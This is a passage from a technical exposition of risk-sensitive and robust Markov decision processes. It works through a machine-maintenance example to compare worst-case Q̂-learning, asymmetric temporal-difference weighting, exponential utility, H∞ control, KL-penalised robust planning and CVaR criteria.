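When the process never ends, a policy's worst return is defined as the highest number $x$ such that the return falls below $x$ with probability zero. If the operator always runs the machine and $q = 0.2$, the sequence in which it breaks on every run has probability zero, as does every other infinite sequence. But the first twenty steps of that sequence have a positive probability, about one in ten million, and later rewards count for less and less, so returns arbitrarily close to that of the full sequence can occur. The worst return for constant running is therefore the return of the full sequence, $-8/(1-0.81) = -42.1$.

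The worst return is easy to compute recursively. If a reward $r$ comes first and an uncertain return $X$ follows, the worst value of $r + \gamma X$ is $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the worst value of $X$. Most non-linear utility functions lack this property, because the utility of a sum of rewards differs from the sum of their utilities. Law, citing Heger, says this makes these functions hard to use in dynamic programming or in learning without a model.

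Let $N(s,a)$ be the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$ with positive probability. The Bellman equation for the worst-outcome criterion is

$$v(s) = \max_a\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in N(s,a)} v(s') \right\}.$$

For the working machine, this becomes

$$v_W = \max\{\,10 + 0.9\min(v_W, v_B),\;\; 5 + 0.9\,v_W\,\},$$

with $v_B = -20 + 0.9\,v_W$ as before. The solution is $v_W = 50$ and $v_B = 25$. Running once and maintaining ever after has a worst return of $10 + 0.9 \times 25 = 32.5$, so the operator maintains the machine.

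### Q̂-learning

The equation assumes that the planner knows which states can follow which. Heger's learning algorithm, Q̂-learning, discovers this by experience. It is a counterpart to Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. Q-learning stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, an estimate of the expected return from taking that action and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards a new sample:

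$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. It has to shrink slowly enough that the estimate can still correct its early errors, but fast enough that chance variations average out. If it does, and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1.

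Q̂-learning replaces the partial move with a minimum:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left\{\hat Q(s,a),\;\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\right\}.$$

*Risk Aware RL* (Tosatto, 2018) describes the update as a memory of the worst sample observed. The update has no learning rate because a minimum, unlike a mean, needs no averaging. A new sample replaces the stored value if it is lower and is otherwise ignored.

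Since the estimates can only fall, they must start at or above their correct values. The largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which is 100 for the machine, is always high enough. If all the estimates started at zero, the first maintenance would produce a sample of 5, the minimum would remain zero, and the estimate for maintenance would never reach its correct value of 50. A low enough starting estimate can also lead to the wrong policy. If the estimate for maintenance started at −50 and the others at 100, the estimate for running would fall only to −42.1, and the learner would end up running the machine for ever.

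With a high enough start, a short argument shows that the algorithm works. Let $\hat Q^*$ be the correct table.

- No estimate ever falls below its correct value. If all the estimates are at or above $\hat Q^*$, so is every new sample, because the observed successor is at least as good as the worst possible one.
- The estimates therefore fall towards some limit $\hat Q^\infty$, with $\hat Q^\infty \ge \hat Q^*$.
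- If every possible transition occurs infinitely often, the limit for each state and action is no higher than the sample from any possible successor, including the worst. Putting $\hat Q^\infty$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for state-action values can then only raise it. Repeating this step leads to $\hat Q^*$, so $\hat Q^\infty \le \hat Q^*$.

The two inequalities together give $\hat Q^\infty = \hat Q^*$. Full convergence thus depends on seeing even the rarest transition many times, because the value of the state it leads to may still be too high when the transition first occurs.

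The table below traces the estimates for a learner that always takes the action with the higher estimate and runs the machine when the two are equal. Runs without a breakdown never change the estimates, so the table omits them.

| Event | Run | Maintain | Broken state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First breakdown and repair | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Second breakdown and repair | 73 | 100 | 70 |
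| 8 rounds of maintenance | 73 | 71.52 | 70 |
| Third breakdown and repair | 73 | 71.52 | 45.7 |
| Fourth breakdown and repair | 51.13 | 71.52 | 44.37 |
| 28 more rounds of maintenance | 51.13 | 51.126 | 44.37 |
| Fifth breakdown and repair | 49.93 | 51.126 | 26.01 |

The first breakdown does not lower the estimate for running, because the broken state still has a value of 100. The repair lowers that value to $-20 + 0.9 \times 100 = 70$, and the second breakdown then lowers the estimate for running to $10 + 0.9 \times 70 = 73$. After the fifth breakdown, the estimate for running is below 50, while the estimate for maintenance approaches 50 from above. The learner has then found the best policy and never runs the machine again, so it never learns that the worst return from running once is 32.5.

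These five breakdowns take about 25 runs on average if $q = 0.2$, but about 5,000 if $q = 0.001$. Until then, the learner spends nearly all its time running the machine. Q̂-learning is least cautious when it has the least experience, because an outcome that has not yet occurred does not affect the estimates. An operator who cannot tolerate even one breakdown needs to know in advance that one is possible, and should solve the Bellman equation instead of learning by trial.

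Taking the minimum also makes the algorithm vulnerable to bad data. Suppose the estimate for maintenance has settled at 50 and a faulty meter then records a single reward of −200 instead of 5. The sample is $-200 + 0.9 \times 50 = -155$, which becomes the new estimate, and later readings cannot raise it. Because −155 is below −42.1, the worst return from running, the learner switches to running. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary Q-learning would lower an estimate of 50 only to 29.5 after the same sample, and later readings would correct the error. For the same reason, Q̂-learning cannot adapt to an improvement. If the owner replaced the machine with one that never breaks, the estimate for running would not rise.

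### The same rule as a worst case over models

Heger's criterion is a special case of Satia and Lave's. Suppose the planner knows which states can follow each action and nothing about how likely they are. The set of plausible distributions for state $s$ and action $a$ is then the set $\Delta(N(s,a))$ of all distributions over the possible successors. The inner problem has a simple solution:

$$\min_{p \in \Delta(N(s,a))} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') \;=\; \min_{s' \in N(s,a)} v(s').$$

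An average cannot be lower than the smallest number averaged, so the left side is at least as large as the right. Putting all the weight on the successor with the lowest value attains that minimum, so the two sides are equal. As with sets bounded by linear inequalities, the minimum lies at a corner, and each corner here is a distribution with a single successor.

With this substitution, the max-min Bellman equation becomes Heger's. The equation is valid for the worst-model problem because the uncertainty set is rectangular: each state and action has its own full set of distributions. The two criteria therefore give the same values and the same optimal policies. Requiring every successor to have positive probability, to reflect the assumption that each is possible, does not change the values, because the probabilities of all but the worst successor can still be arbitrarily small.

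In the machine example, the equivalent uncertainty set lets $q$ take any value from 0 to 1. Nature picks $q = 1$, and the formula from the first section gives constant running a return of $(10-18)/(0.1+0.09) = -42.1$, the same as the worst return.

### The cost of ignoring probabilities

Suppose the operator knows that $q$ is exactly 0.001. Constant running has an expected return of

$$\frac{10 - 0.018}{0.1 + 0.00009} = 99.7,$$

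so insisting on maintenance, worth 50, costs the operator half of the expected return.

This gives very little protection. Running the machine returns 100 if it never breaks down. One breakdown lowers the return by at most 27, and two by at most 48.9, so the return falls below 50 only if the machine breaks down at least three times, early and close together. The probability of this is less than one in ten million, and the operator gives up 49.7 in expected return to avoid it.

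A planner whose uncertainty set shrinks as data accumulate would soon choose differently. After 38 runs without a breakdown, Hoeffding's inequality at 95 per cent confidence gives an upper limit for $q$ of 0.220. This is just below the break-even point, so the worst-model criterion then favours running. Experience can move worst-model planning and Q̂-learning in opposite directions. If the initial upper limit for $q$ is high, the worst-model planner starts by maintaining and may later run, while the Q̂-learner starts by running and later maintains.

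The criterion can also lead to bad decisions when no safe action exists. Law reports a 2003 experiment in which Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a grid world with a cliff and unreliable movements. When the agent always took the action with the best estimate, it learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square, because the worst outcome of walking was to incur the penalty for several steps and fall anyway. A route with a small chance of a fall counts the same as one with a certain fall if their worst outcomes are otherwise equal. Jumping at once is then preferable as long as each step adds more penalty than discounting the delayed fall removes. When the agent sometimes explored at random, it found a path very close to the edge.

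Gaskett concluded that this degree of pessimism suits games against an opponent but not other problems. The machine example supports a slightly wider use, since maintenance guarantees a return of 50, and an owner who would be ruined by a single breakdown might reasonably want that guarantee. But the case for the criterion then depends on there being an acceptable action whose worst outcome is clearly better than the others'.

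One way to soften the criterion is to mix the best and the worst outcome, an old proposal from decision theory that Law describes as the Hurwicz criterion. With weight $h$ on the best outcome and $1-h$ on the worst, the value of running becomes

$$10 + 0.9\,[\,h\,v_W + (1-h)\,v_B\,].$$

This is the ordinary Bellman expression with $1-h$ in place of $q$. The operator runs the machine if $h$ is above 0.778 and maintains it otherwise, whatever the true breakdown probability. The mixture therefore makes the operator less pessimistic but no better at distinguishing a rare breakdown from a common one. Gaskett's version of Q-learning applied a similar weighting. With equal weights it remained about as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, although the agent sometimes reached its goal.

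### Approximate values and generalised MDPs

A table with one entry for every state and action is too large for most practical problems, so learners often use an approximation such as a neural network. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, studied how much this can reduce performance. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, had addressed the same question for expected returns. Heger extended the analysis to the minimax criterion, added new results for expected returns and showed how the two kinds of problem relate.

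A standard bound for expected returns appears in the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023). Suppose an approximate value function is off by at most $e$ in every state, and the planner follows the greedy policy, which takes the action that looks best according to those approximate values. The loss $L$, the largest shortfall of this policy's value from the optimal value in any state, satisfies

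$$L \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,e.$$

The proof compares one round of updates starting from the approximate values with one starting from the optimal values. The results differ by at most $\gamma e$. The greedy policy's true values differ from the approximate ones by at most $e + L$, and a round of updates for that policy shrinks this difference to at most $\gamma(e + L)$. Adding the two gives $L \le \gamma e + \gamma(e+L)$, which rearranges to the bound.

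The argument uses only the fact that an update shrinks differences by the factor $\gamma$. This also holds when the update takes a minimum over successors instead of an average, because changing every number in a list by at most $d$ changes the smallest by at most $d$. The same bound therefore holds for the worst-outcome criterion. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss can be up to 18 times the error.

The machine does not reach this limit under either criterion. In this example, it takes larger errors to cause a wrong choice under the worst-outcome criterion than under expected returns, but the resulting loss is also larger. For expected returns with $q = 0.2$, errors of 1.2 in the two states can be enough to make the operator switch from running the machine to maintenance, at a loss of 4.2. Under the worst-outcome criterion, the errors must be about 9.8, for example values of 40.2 and 34.8 instead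 of 50 and 25. The operator then runs the machine, and the worst return falls by 92.1, from 50 to −42.1.

Szepesvári and Littman turned this shared property into a general theory in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (1996). Their generalised MDPs allow other operations in place of the average over next states and the maximum over actions, provided that these operations never enlarge the differences between value functions. An average followed by a maximum gives an ordinary MDP. A minimum over possible successors followed by a maximum gives Heger's problem, and a suitable treatment of the opponent's moves gives a two-player game. The inner minimum of a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set also meets the condition.

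In each case, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution and value iteration converges to it. Szepesvári and Littman also proved a convergence theorem for learning algorithms that update one entry at a time as experience arrives. The theorem covers more than one criterion, so researchers do not need a new convergence proof each time they change how a learner weighs outcomes. It does not help them choose a sensible way to weigh outcomes.

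### Giving more weight to bad surprises

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) objected that the worst-case criterion is too restrictive because, as Law puts their point, it takes account of severe but extremely rare events that may never occur. Their alternative keeps the probabilities but makes the learner respond more strongly to bad news than to good. It modifies the temporal difference, the term in square brackets in the Q-learning update, which measures how far a new sample lies above or below the current estimate. Before multiplying this difference $x$ by the learning rate, the algorithm replaces it with

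$$\chi^\kappa(x) = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\,x & \text{if } x > 0, \\ (1+\kappa)\,x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1. At zero, the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. Positive values make it risk-averse and negative values risk-seeking. With $\kappa = 0.5$, an outcome worse than the current estimate moves the estimate three times as far as an outcome better by the same amount.

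The estimate for running the machine settles where the weighted upward and downward moves balance. An ordinary planner would compute the same value after multiplying the odds of a breakdown by $(1+\kappa)/(1-\kappa)$. If $q = 0.2$, the odds are 1 to 4, and $\kappa = 0.5$ raises them to 3 to 4, a breakdown probability of 0.43.

The decision now depends on the true value of $q$. At $q = 0.2$, where running is only slightly better on average, the operator chooses maintenance for any $\kappa$ above 0.067. At $q = 0.001$, the operator keeps running unless $\kappa$ exceeds 0.993. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, the adjusted breakdown probability approaches 1 for every positive $q$, and the method approaches Heger's criterion, which is also the limit of exponential utility as risk aversion grows without bound.

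The algorithm converges under the usual conditions for Q-learning. Unlike Q̂-learning, it needs a learning rate, requires the user to choose $\kappa$, and offers no guarantee about the worst return. Mihatsch and Neuneier suggested starting with a small $\kappa$, letting the algorithm converge and then raising $\kappa$ in later runs. With $\kappa = 0.9$ and $q = 0.001$, the operator runs the machine, and returns close to −42.1 remain possible, though unlikely.

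A less obvious drawback is that the result depends on when chance is resolved, not just on the distribution of the total return. Suppose there is no discounting and the learner has a 0.25 probability of winning 100 and otherwise gets nothing. With $\kappa = 0.5$, this gamble is worth 10 if it is settled by a single draw. If the learner must instead win two fair coin tosses and sees the result of each, the algorithm applies the risk adjustment twice, and the gamble is worth only 6.25 before the first toss, although the chance of winning is the same.

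## Exponential utility and robust control as worst cases over models, 1972–2023

A year before Satia and Lave published their max-min method, Howard and Matheson (1972) proposed a criterion for a planner who knows the transition model but dislikes variable returns, so it involves no uncertainty set. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits them with the first study of risk-sensitive MDPs. Later work in engineering, economics and computer science showed that their criterion is also a worst case over models, with a penalty for departing from the nominal model.

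### Exponential utility

A planner with exponential utility minimises the average of $e^{-\beta X}$, where $X$ is the return and $\beta > 0$ sets the aversion to risk. Low returns make the exponential large, so they weigh more in the average. Taking a logarithm turns this average back into units of reward:

$$\rho_\beta(X) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta X}\right].$$

This is the certain return that the planner considers exactly as good as the uncertain return $X$. For small $\beta$, it is close to the mean of $X$ minus $\beta/2$ times its variance.

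Suppose the operator runs the machine once, with $q = 0.2$, and the next state is worth 50 if the machine still works and 25 if it is broken. The mean is 45 and the variance is 100. With $\beta = 0.0216$, the approximation gives 43.9 and the exact formula gives 43.8, so the operator would give up about 1.2 in expected value to avoid the uncertainty.

Unlike most non-linear utility functions, the exponential works with a Bellman equation, because rewards already received multiply every $e^{-\beta X}$ by the same factor and so cannot change which action is best. The criterion also gives the same result whether the planner applies it once to the total reward or step by step. For example, a 0.25 chance of winning 100 is worth the same whether one draw or two coin tosses decide it, whereas the two values differ under Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) note in *RASR*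 that no other convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution of returns has this consistency.

The parameter $\beta$ depends on the unit of money. If the operator counts in cents instead of euros, $\beta$ must be divided by 100 to keep the decisions unchanged.

Without discounting, the criterion can also be infinite even when the expected cost is finite. Suppose a fault costs 1 per day and each day's repair succeeds with probability 0.2. The expected cost is 5. With each extra day, the probability that the fault has lasted that long shrinks by a factor of 0.8, while the exponential of the cost grows by a factor of $e^\beta$. Once $\beta$ reaches about 0.223, the expected exponential is infinite. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider undiscounted problems that eventually end under every policy. In these problems, a stationary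 optimal policy with a finite value exists if $\beta$ is small enough.

### A game against a disturbance

Jacobson (1973) applied exponential utility to linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise and related the result to a game in which an opponent chooses the noise. A one-step example shows the connection. It follows the engineering convention of minimising cost, which here is the negative of the reward.

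Let $x$ be the distance of a system from its target, and let a disturbance $w$ move it to $x + w$, at a cost of $(x+w)^2$. An opponent chooses $w$ to make the cost as high as possible but pays a penalty of $\theta w^2$:

$$\max_w \left\{(x+w)^2 - \theta w^2\right\}.$$

If $\theta > 1$, setting the derivative to zero gives $w = x/(\theta-1)$, and the maximum is

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta-1}\,x^2.$$

If $\theta < 1$, the cost grows faster than the penalty, so the opponent can make the difference arbitrarily large. The difference is also unbounded at $\theta = 1$ unless $x = 0$.

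Now replace the opponent with Gaussian noise of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and apply exponential utility to the cost. The result is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta(x+w)^2}\right] = \frac{x^2}{1-2\beta\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\log(1-2\beta\sigma^2),$$

provided that $2\beta\sigma^2 < 1$. The last term does not depend on $x$. The coefficient on $x^2$ equals $\theta/(\theta-1)$ when

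$$\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta\sigma^2}.$$

Both calculations also break down at the same point, since $\theta = 1$ when $2\beta\sigma^2 = 1$. A controller that can influence $x$ therefore makes the same choice whether it uses exponential utility under random noise or plans against a penalised opponent.

That choice now depends on the amount of noise. Suppose the system starts at $y$ and the controller can shift it by $u$, at a cost of $u^2$, before the disturbance arrives. With ordinary expected cost, the best shift is $-y/2$ for any $\sigma^2$, because the noise only adds a constant. Under exponential utility with $\beta = 0.25$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so that $\theta = 2$, the controller minimises $u^2 + 2(y+u)^2$ and shifts the system by $-2y/3$. Engineers use the term "certainty equivalence" for the rule that the controller may ignore the noise. According to Coraluppi and Marcus's 1998 technical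 report, *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Jacobson found that this rule no longer holds in its original form under exponential utility.

The game also gives a guarantee that needs no probabilities. Since the maximum is $\theta x^2/(\theta-1)$, every disturbance satisfies

$$(x+w)^2 \le \frac{\theta}{\theta-1}\,x^2 + \theta w^2.$$

For a system that starts on target, the cost is at most $\theta$ times the squared size of the disturbance. H∞ control seeks controllers that guarantee such a bound over many steps. Small disturbances must therefore have small effects, but the disturbance can be any size. A designer usually wants $\theta$ as low as possible. In the example, $\theta$ must be above 1, and the coefficient on $x^2$ grows without bound as $\theta$ approaches 1.

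An uncontrolled system needs a larger $\theta$ when there are several steps. If $n$ disturbances add up before the cost is incurred, the coefficient becomes $\theta/(\theta-n)$, so the guarantee exists only for $\theta > n$. A controller that corrects part of each disturbance before the next one arrives can lower this threshold.

Glover and Doyle (1988) linked H∞ control to exponential utility for linear systems, and Başar and Bernhard's 1995 book treats H∞ control as a minimax design problem.

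### KL divergence and the variational formula

The agreement between the two calculations is a special case of a result that holds for any distribution and any return. It measures nature's departure from the nominal model by the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under $\hat p$. If the breakdown probability is 0.3 and its nominal value is 0.2, the divergence is $0.3\log 1.5 + 0.7\log 0.875 = 0.028$.

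The variational formula, which Grand-Clément gives in terms of rewards, is

$$\rho_\beta(X) = \min_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[X] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\right\}.$$

To derive it, let $x_i$ be the return in outcome $i$, and let $p^*$ be the distribution obtained by multiplying each nominal probability by $e^{-\beta x_i}$ and rescaling:

$$p^*_i = \frac{\hat p_i\, e^{-\beta x_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \hat p_j\, e^{-\beta x_j}.$$

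Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives, for any $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_p[X] + \log Z.$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and rearranging,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[X] + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term on the right is $\rho_\beta(X)$. The second is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so the minimum is $\rho_\beta(X)$ and nature's best choice is $p^*$.

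This also explains the value of $\theta$ in the control example. Shifting the mean of Gaussian noise by $w$ produces a KL divergence of $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Weighting this by $1/\beta$ gives a penalty of $w^2/(2\beta\sigma^2)$, which equals $\theta w^2$. Nature can also increase the variance of the noise, and this accounts for the rest of the extra cost, which does not depend on $x$.

In the machine example, the two future values differ by 25, so nature multiplies the odds of a breakdown by $e^{25\beta}$. The nominal odds are 1 to 4. Raising them to 3 to 7, which corresponds to $q = 0.3$, requires $e^{25\beta} = 12/7$, or $\beta \approx 0.0216$.

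The planner thus uses a breakdown probability of 0.3, but adds back nature's penalty. The expected future value at $q = 0.3$ is 42.5 and the penalty is $0.028/0.0216 = 1.3$, which add up to the 43.8 found earlier. Running the machine is then worth $10 + 0.9 \times 43.8 = 49.4$, more than the 48.25 under the interval from 0.1 to 0.3 but still less than the 50 from maintenance.

Economists have used the formula in the other direction, starting from distrust of the model. In Hansen and Sargent's work, a household or central bank has a nominal model of the economy but suspects it is somewhat wrong. The decision maker therefore imagines an opponent who distorts the model and incurs a KL penalty, whose weight $1/\beta$ expresses confidence in the model. Behaviour that looks like strong aversion to risk may then be partly a response to doubt about the model. An observer cannot distinguish the two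 explanations from choices alone, because the formula makes them equivalent.

The statistical meaning of the KL divergence helps in choosing the weight. If the distorted model is true, the divergence is the average amount by which each observation raises that model's log-likelihood relative to the nominal model's. If $q$ is really 0.3, the likelihood ratio of 0.3 to 0.2 is typically only 2.3 after 30 runs, but about 17 after 100. Hansen and Sargent argue for choosing the weight so that the worst-case model would be hard to distinguish from the nominal one using the available data.

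### The worst outcome as a limit

As $\beta$ grows, the penalty $1/\beta$ shrinks, and nature can afford to put nearly all the probability on the worst outcome. If that outcome has return $m$ and nominal probability $p$, putting all the probability on it costs nature $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{p}$, and therefore

$$m \;\le\; \rho_\beta(X) \;\le\; m + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{p}.$$

Both bounds approach $m$. Coraluppi and Marcus prove that, for problems with finitely many steps, the large-risk limit of the exponential criterion is Heger's worst-outcome criterion. They extend the result to discounted problems without a final step.

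Because the probability appears only inside a logarithm, even a rare bad outcome can greatly lower the value of the future. With $\beta = 1$ and future values of 50 without a breakdown and 25 with one, that value is about 26.6 when the probability of a breakdown is 0.2, and still only about 31.9 when it is 0.001.

Since the criterion runs from the mean at $\beta = 0$ to the worst outcome at $\beta = \infty$, one might expect intermediate values of $\beta$ to offer sensible compromises between the two. Coraluppi and Marcus show by example that they need not. Converted to rewards, with a constant added, their example has three options:

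| Option | Fee | Payment | Mean | Worst | Value at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 or 0, equally likely | 1.00 | 0 | 0.950 |
| B | 0.01 | 1 with probability 0.98; 2 or 0 with probability 0.01 each | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.989 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 for certain | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.980 |

The planner chooses B at $\beta = 0.1$, and at every other $\beta$ between about 0.02 and 0.93, although A has both a higher mean and a better worst outcome. Raising $\beta$ from zero therefore lowers the worst outcome at first and improves it only when the planner switches to C.

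B has a variance of 0.02, against 1 for A, so someone who wants a predictable return may reasonably prefer it. The example counts against exponential utility only if the planner wants to balance just the mean and the worst outcome.

Coraluppi and Marcus propose maximising the mean subject to a floor on the worst outcome. If the planner breaks ties on the mean by choosing the policy with the better worst outcome, no other policy can do better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The disadvantage is that the best action may depend on the rewards received so far.

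Suppose the operator of the machine accepts no return below 32.5, and $q = 0.2$. Constant maintenance, worth 50, is the only stationary policy that meets this floor, because if the operator keeps running the machine, it could break down every time. But the operator can instead run the machine until it first breaks and maintain it ever after. This policy has a mean return of 51.8, and its worst return is 32.5, which occurs if the first run ends in a breakdown. The operator has to remember whether a breakdown has occurred, since a repaired machine is in the same state as one that has never broken.

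### Are there stationary optimal policies?

Coraluppi and Marcus also state that, with discounting and no final step, neither exponential utility nor the worst-outcome criterion has a stationary optimal policy in general. For exponential utility the claim is correct. Discounting multiplies later returns by a factor below 1, and scaling a return changes the effective aversion to risk:

$$\rho_\beta(\gamma X) = \gamma\,\rho_{\gamma\beta}(X).$$

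Hau and colleagues use this identity in *RASR* to derive a Bellman equation in which the risk parameter shrinks with time. With a known transition model, it is

$$v_t(s) = \max_a\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho_{\beta\gamma^{t+1}}\big(v_{t+1}(s')\big)\right\},$$

where $s'$ is the random next state. The optimal policy needs no coin-tossing and no memory of past states, but it may depend on the time.

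For the machine with $q = 0.2$, running is better when the parameter in this equation is below about 0.0104. An operator who starts with $\beta = 0.04$ maintains the machine for 12 steps and runs it from then on. By that point, the present value of the loss from a breakdown is so small that the operator is nearly indifferent to the risk. But an operator who reconsidered after 12 steps, again with $\beta = 0.04$, would put off running the machine for another 12.

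The claim is wrong for the worst-outcome criterion when the planner observes the state. Heger's Bellman equation has no risk parameter that could change with time, so taking the maximising action in each state gives a stationary optimal policy.

Coraluppi and Marcus's own formulas lead to the same conclusion. They show that the problem starting one step later is the original problem with values multiplied by $\gamma$ and the risk parameter changed from $\beta$ to $\gamma\beta$. As $\beta$ tends to infinity, $\gamma\beta$ does too, so in the limit the two problems differ only in scale and have the same optimal actions.

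Their claim is easier to defend when the planner cannot observe the state. Each possible state then has its own worst total so far, and the planner has to weigh the differences between these totals against future rewards. Discounting shrinks future rewards at each step, so the same differences matter more as time passes.

One can avoid the time dependence by keeping the risk parameter fixed and discounting outside the logarithm:

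$$v(s) = \max_a\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho_{\beta}\big(v(s')\big)\right\}.$$

The calculation for the machine with $\beta = 0.0216$ used this version. Coraluppi and Marcus trace it to Porteus's work in the 1970s and note that Hansen and Sargent proposed a similar form in 1995 for linear systems with quadratic costs. This version has a stationary optimal policy, which value iteration or policy iteration can find, but in general the policy does not maximise the expected utility of the total return for any utility function.

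A planner who prefers the original criterion can instead plan for a finite number of steps and act arbitrarily afterwards, because the later rewards hardly matter. The machine's rewards range from −20 to 10, so planning 76 steps ahead is enough to come within 0.1 of the optimum.

### Osogami's equivalences

The variational formula concerns the distribution of the whole return, not the transition probabilities of a robust MDP. Osogami connected the two for problems with finitely many steps and no discounting. In terms of rewards, maximising exponential utility is equivalent to solving

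$$\max_\pi \min_P\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\left[\sum_t r_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\big\|\,\hat P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

The probability of a sequence of states is a product of transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The divergence between two distributions over whole sequences is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Because the penalty on nature's choice of distribution separates by step in this way, the problem has a Bellman equation with a separate inner problem for each state and action.

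The formulas in Osogami's paper weight the divergence by the risk parameter, but the correct weight is its reciprocal. As printed, they penalize nature's distortions more heavily when the planner is more averse to risk, when the penalty should be lighter. For the machine with $\beta = 0.0216$, the correct weight is about 46. With a weight of 0.0216, nature could distort the model with almost no penalty and would make a breakdown practically certain. The paper's version of the variational formula also takes the expected cost under the nominal distribution instead of nature's. These look like misprints and do not affect the equivalence.

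Osogami's other equivalences concern conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes. It is also a worst case:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(X) = \min_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[X] \;:\; p_i \le \frac{\hat p_i}{\lambda}\ \text{for every outcome } i\right\}.$$

Nature may raise any probability by a factor of at most $1/\lambda$. The worst-case expectation equals the mean when $\lambda = 1$ and tends to the worst outcome as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Each probability is limited to an interval that starts at zero, so the sorting procedure for interval bounds solves the inner problem.

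When only the worst two thirds of the machine's outcomes count, the highest breakdown probability is $0.2/(2/3) = 0.3$. No penalty applies within the limits, so running the machine is worth 48.25, the same as with the interval from 0.1 to 0.3.

Osogami proved that a robust MDP with these limits on every transition is equivalent to an MDP with a known model in which the planner, at each step, takes the CVaR of the next state's value instead of its average. If the rewards are also random, the planner first replaces each reward with its own CVaR, which protects against errors in the reward distribution.

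A small $\lambda$ makes the planner ignore good outcomes. Suppose three successors worth 0, 5 and 10 have nominal probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, nature changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which lowers the value from 5.5 to 2. Osogami's more general theorem allows weighted averages of CVaRs for different values of $\lambda$. Equal weights on $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ give probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 and a value of 3.75, so the best outcome still affects the value. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) also discusses how to construct uncertainty sets from such risk measures.

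These equivalences make some robust problems easier to solve, since the planner only has to replace the average at each step with a risk measure. They also give a concrete meaning to parameters such as $\beta$ and $\lambda$, which are otherwise hard to choose.

A risk-averse planner is not necessarily protected against the model errors that are likely. The planner's attitude to risk determines the size of the distortion, while the likely error depends on the data. After 10,000 runs with 2,000 breakdowns, a planner with $\lambda = 2/3$ still acts as if the breakdown probability $q$ were 0.3, which the records all but rule out. After 38 runs without a breakdown, the nominal estimate is zero, and both CVaR and the KL penalty keep it at zero, although Hoeffding's inequality allows values up to 0.220. Protecting against estimation errors with a risk measure would require adjusting its parameter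 to the amount of data and starting from a nominal model that gives every plausible event some probability.

### CVaR of the total return

Applying CVaR at each step differs from applying it to the total return. Suppose an operator runs a machine twice, and each run independently causes an undiscounted loss of 25 with probability 0.2. The total loss is 50 with probability 0.04 and 25 with probability 0.32.

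With $\lambda = 0.2$ at each step, nature may multiply any probability by up to 5. This is enough to make each loss certain, so the planner assumes a total loss of 50. The worst fifth of total outcomes consists of the 0.04 chance of losing 50 and a 0.16 chance of losing 25, so its average loss is only $(0.04 \times 50 + 0.16 \times 25)/0.2 = 30$.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, explained the difference as one of budgets. The CVaR of the total return is also a worst-case expected return, but nature has a single budget for each sequence of events. If $\delta_t$ is the factor by which nature changes the probability of the transition at step $t$, the limit is

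$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

In the example, making both losses certain would require multiplying their joint probability of 0.04 by $5 \times 5 = 25$, which exceeds the budget of 5. Nature can only raise that probability to 0.2 and put the remaining 0.8 on exactly one loss. With CVaR at each step, the budget is renewed every time, so nature can make the loss certain at every step. Chow and colleagues therefore consider the step-by-step version very conservative.

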